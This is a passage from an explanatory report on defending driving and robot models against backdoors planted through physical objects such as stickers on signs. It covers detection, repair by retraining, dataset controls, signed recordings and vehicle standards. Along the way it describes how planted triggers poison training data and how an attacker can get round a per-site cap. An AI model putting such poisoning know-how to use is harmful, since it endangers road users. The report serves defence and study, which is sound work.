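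After a suspicious run on a familiar task, the second part of the detector also switches to the pair of layers where that run looked most unusual. In tests with a different attack on unfamiliar tasks, this part detected 73.6% of the triggered runs, while the first part detected only 15.2%. The detector may therefore need to detect the backdoor once on a familiar task before it performs well on new ones.

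### Removing a backdoor without finding the poisoned data

The same paper tests a way to repair a backdoored robot model. The defender copies the model and trains the copy to move as the original does without the trigger, whether or not the trigger is in view. After this training, the robot completed its ordinary task in 94.8% of runs with GoBA's box present, up from 0.4%, and its performance without the box hardly changed. However, the training requires scenes that contain the trigger, so the defender first has to find out what the trigger is.

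Training on trusted clean data doesn't require that knowledge. Training on 3,000 clean images removed the football backdoor from the driving model that Ni and colleagues attacked. Wenger and colleagues left out a defence called Fine-Pruning because it also needs a trusted clean set, which their victim didn't have. A manufacturer with its own test cars could collect such a set, but would have to keep the planted object out of it. Clips recorded before the object appeared, or on closed roads, would be safer than recent clips from the same streets.

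### Limiting a planted object's influence on the data

A developer can also make poisoning harder before training starts by controlling which recordings enter the dataset and how they are presented to the model. None of the physical-trigger studies described here tested the following five controls as defences, although some of their results are relevant.

A cap on clips per location limits how much an attacker can gain from one busy junction. In the invented fleet, a cap of two clips per site, combined with the removal of near-duplicates, cut the stickered clips from 90 to 20. If this also cut the clean stop-sign clips from 20,000 to 10,000, the sticker would still appear in 0.2% of all stop-sign clips. If similar stickers appeared in 0.01% of speed-limit clips, the sticker would be 20 times as common on stop signs as on speed-limit signs, down from 45 times before the cap. So a cap weakens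 a false cue but doesn't remove it, and an attacker can respond by using more sites.

Collecting each kind of sign from many places also dilutes the cue. Patel and colleagues' billboard experiment comes closest to testing this. The attack weakened as more of the town's traffic lights had no billboard during training. Clips of the same sign from before and after a sticker appeared would be especially useful, because the model can learn from them that the sign means the same thing without the sticker.

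Developers can hold out whole areas for testing. If they split clips at random, the same junction may be in both the training and test sets, and a model that has learned to recognise the junction will score well. Testing in a different town would expose that mistake, but not a backdoor that responds only to a planted sticker, unless the sticker was also in that town.

The control aimed most directly at planted objects is a search for anything that predicts a label too well. A simple measure for an object $o$ and a label $y$ is

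$$\text{lift}(o, y) = \frac{P(y \mid o)}{P(y)}$$

Suppose the sticker appears in 90 stop-sign clips and two speed-limit clips, and stop signs make up 2% of all clips. A clip with the sticker has a 98% chance of showing a stop sign, which is 49 times the rate for all clips, so the lift is 49. Many legitimate things, such as the white line painted at a junction, would also score highly, so a person would have to review the results.

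The search works only if software can recognise the object, and annotators of road scenes rarely label stickers. The graph method that Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to find ready-made triggers also relies on lists of the objects in each picture. A defender would need to reverse the method to look for objects that appear with only one class.

*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) proposes software that learns to represent triggers and objects separately, so it can flag unfamiliar combinations before training. According to the paper, fewer defences examine the data before training than look for poisoned samples in models that already have a backdoor.

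If a search turns up a suspicious object, developers could paste it onto images of signs from every other class and keep the true labels. This might help, because Wenger and colleagues found that training on correctly labelled pictures of people in ordinary glasses made the network much less likely to respond to sunglasses other than the trigger. They did not test this against the trigger itself.

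Swapping or masking backgrounds makes the rest of the scene useless as a cue. A developer could cut out each traffic light and paste it into other streets, or blank out everything around it. This should work well against a billboard, a cone beside a sign, or the buildings at a junction. It would not help against a sticker on the sign itself, because the sticker would be cut out along with the sign. Driving models also need some of the background, for example to tell which lane a traffic light controls.

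### Signed recordings and provenance records

Cameras can attach a digital signature to each recording, which lets a developer confirm that the file came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since. A provenance record adds where and when the camera made the recording and who has handled it.

These measures would block many published attacks, including pasted triggers, edited pixels and altered measurements, if the attacker couldn't obtain the signing keys. They don't help against a planted object. The sticker really was on the sign when the car drove past, so the recording is authentic and its signature is valid. A dishonest robot operator's demonstrations would also have valid signatures, because they accurately record the operator doing the wrong thing.

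*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* suggests that future work should explore encryption and secure transmission for vehicle datasets, but these measures protect a recording only after the camera has made it.

Provenance records could still help after an incident. If engineers discovered a sticker at one junction, the records would let them find every clip recorded there, check when the sticker first appeared, and remove the affected clips.

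### Standards and regulation

Gupta and Passerone divide attacks on vehicle vision into those on data, models and inputs. A planted object starts as an input to the camera and ends up as training data, so it doesn't fit neatly into either the input or the data category. Vehicle rules have a similar gap, because they mostly cover deliberate attacks and AI errors in separate documents.

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to obtain cyber-security approval for each type of vehicle. It defines a threat as any "potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system, organisation or individual (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), which is broad enough to include a planted object. Its examples of threats seem more conventional. Britain submitted the *Proposal on operator risks* in April 2026 to expand them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The proposal covers false messages, injected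 code, viruses and changes to data held in the vehicle, but not training data or changes to the vehicle's surroundings. A UN working group has also adopted a clarification of the regulation's scope, which goes to a vote in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO, 2021) sets out how to manage cyber-security risks in road vehicles. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), manufacturers following the standard should analyse the possible attack paths behind each threat and protect properties such as the integrity of an asset. A manufacturer could treat its training data as an asset and a sticker on a sign as an attack path, but it would have to make that connection itself. Slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform, *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), do list poisoned training data as a threat and recommend data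 validation.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, has the most detailed requirements on training data. It describes a dataset life cycle that runs from requirements and design to verification and maintenance. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers have to look for weaknesses in the data that could affect safety and link each safety requirement to a requirement on the dataset. A sticker that appears almost only on stop signs could count as such a weakness, whether or not anyone planted it.

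The specification covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors (ISO, 2024), not by attackers. An August 2024 draft from ISO includes a section on checking which features a model relies on. Such checks could reveal a planted cue, but the draft's table of related publications includes no cyber-security standard. ISO has listed the specification for revision since February 2026.

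NIST's 2025 taxonomy deals with poisoning most directly, but it classifies attacks and defences and doesn't impose requirements on manufacturers. It has no separate entry for an attacker who can only alter the physical scene.
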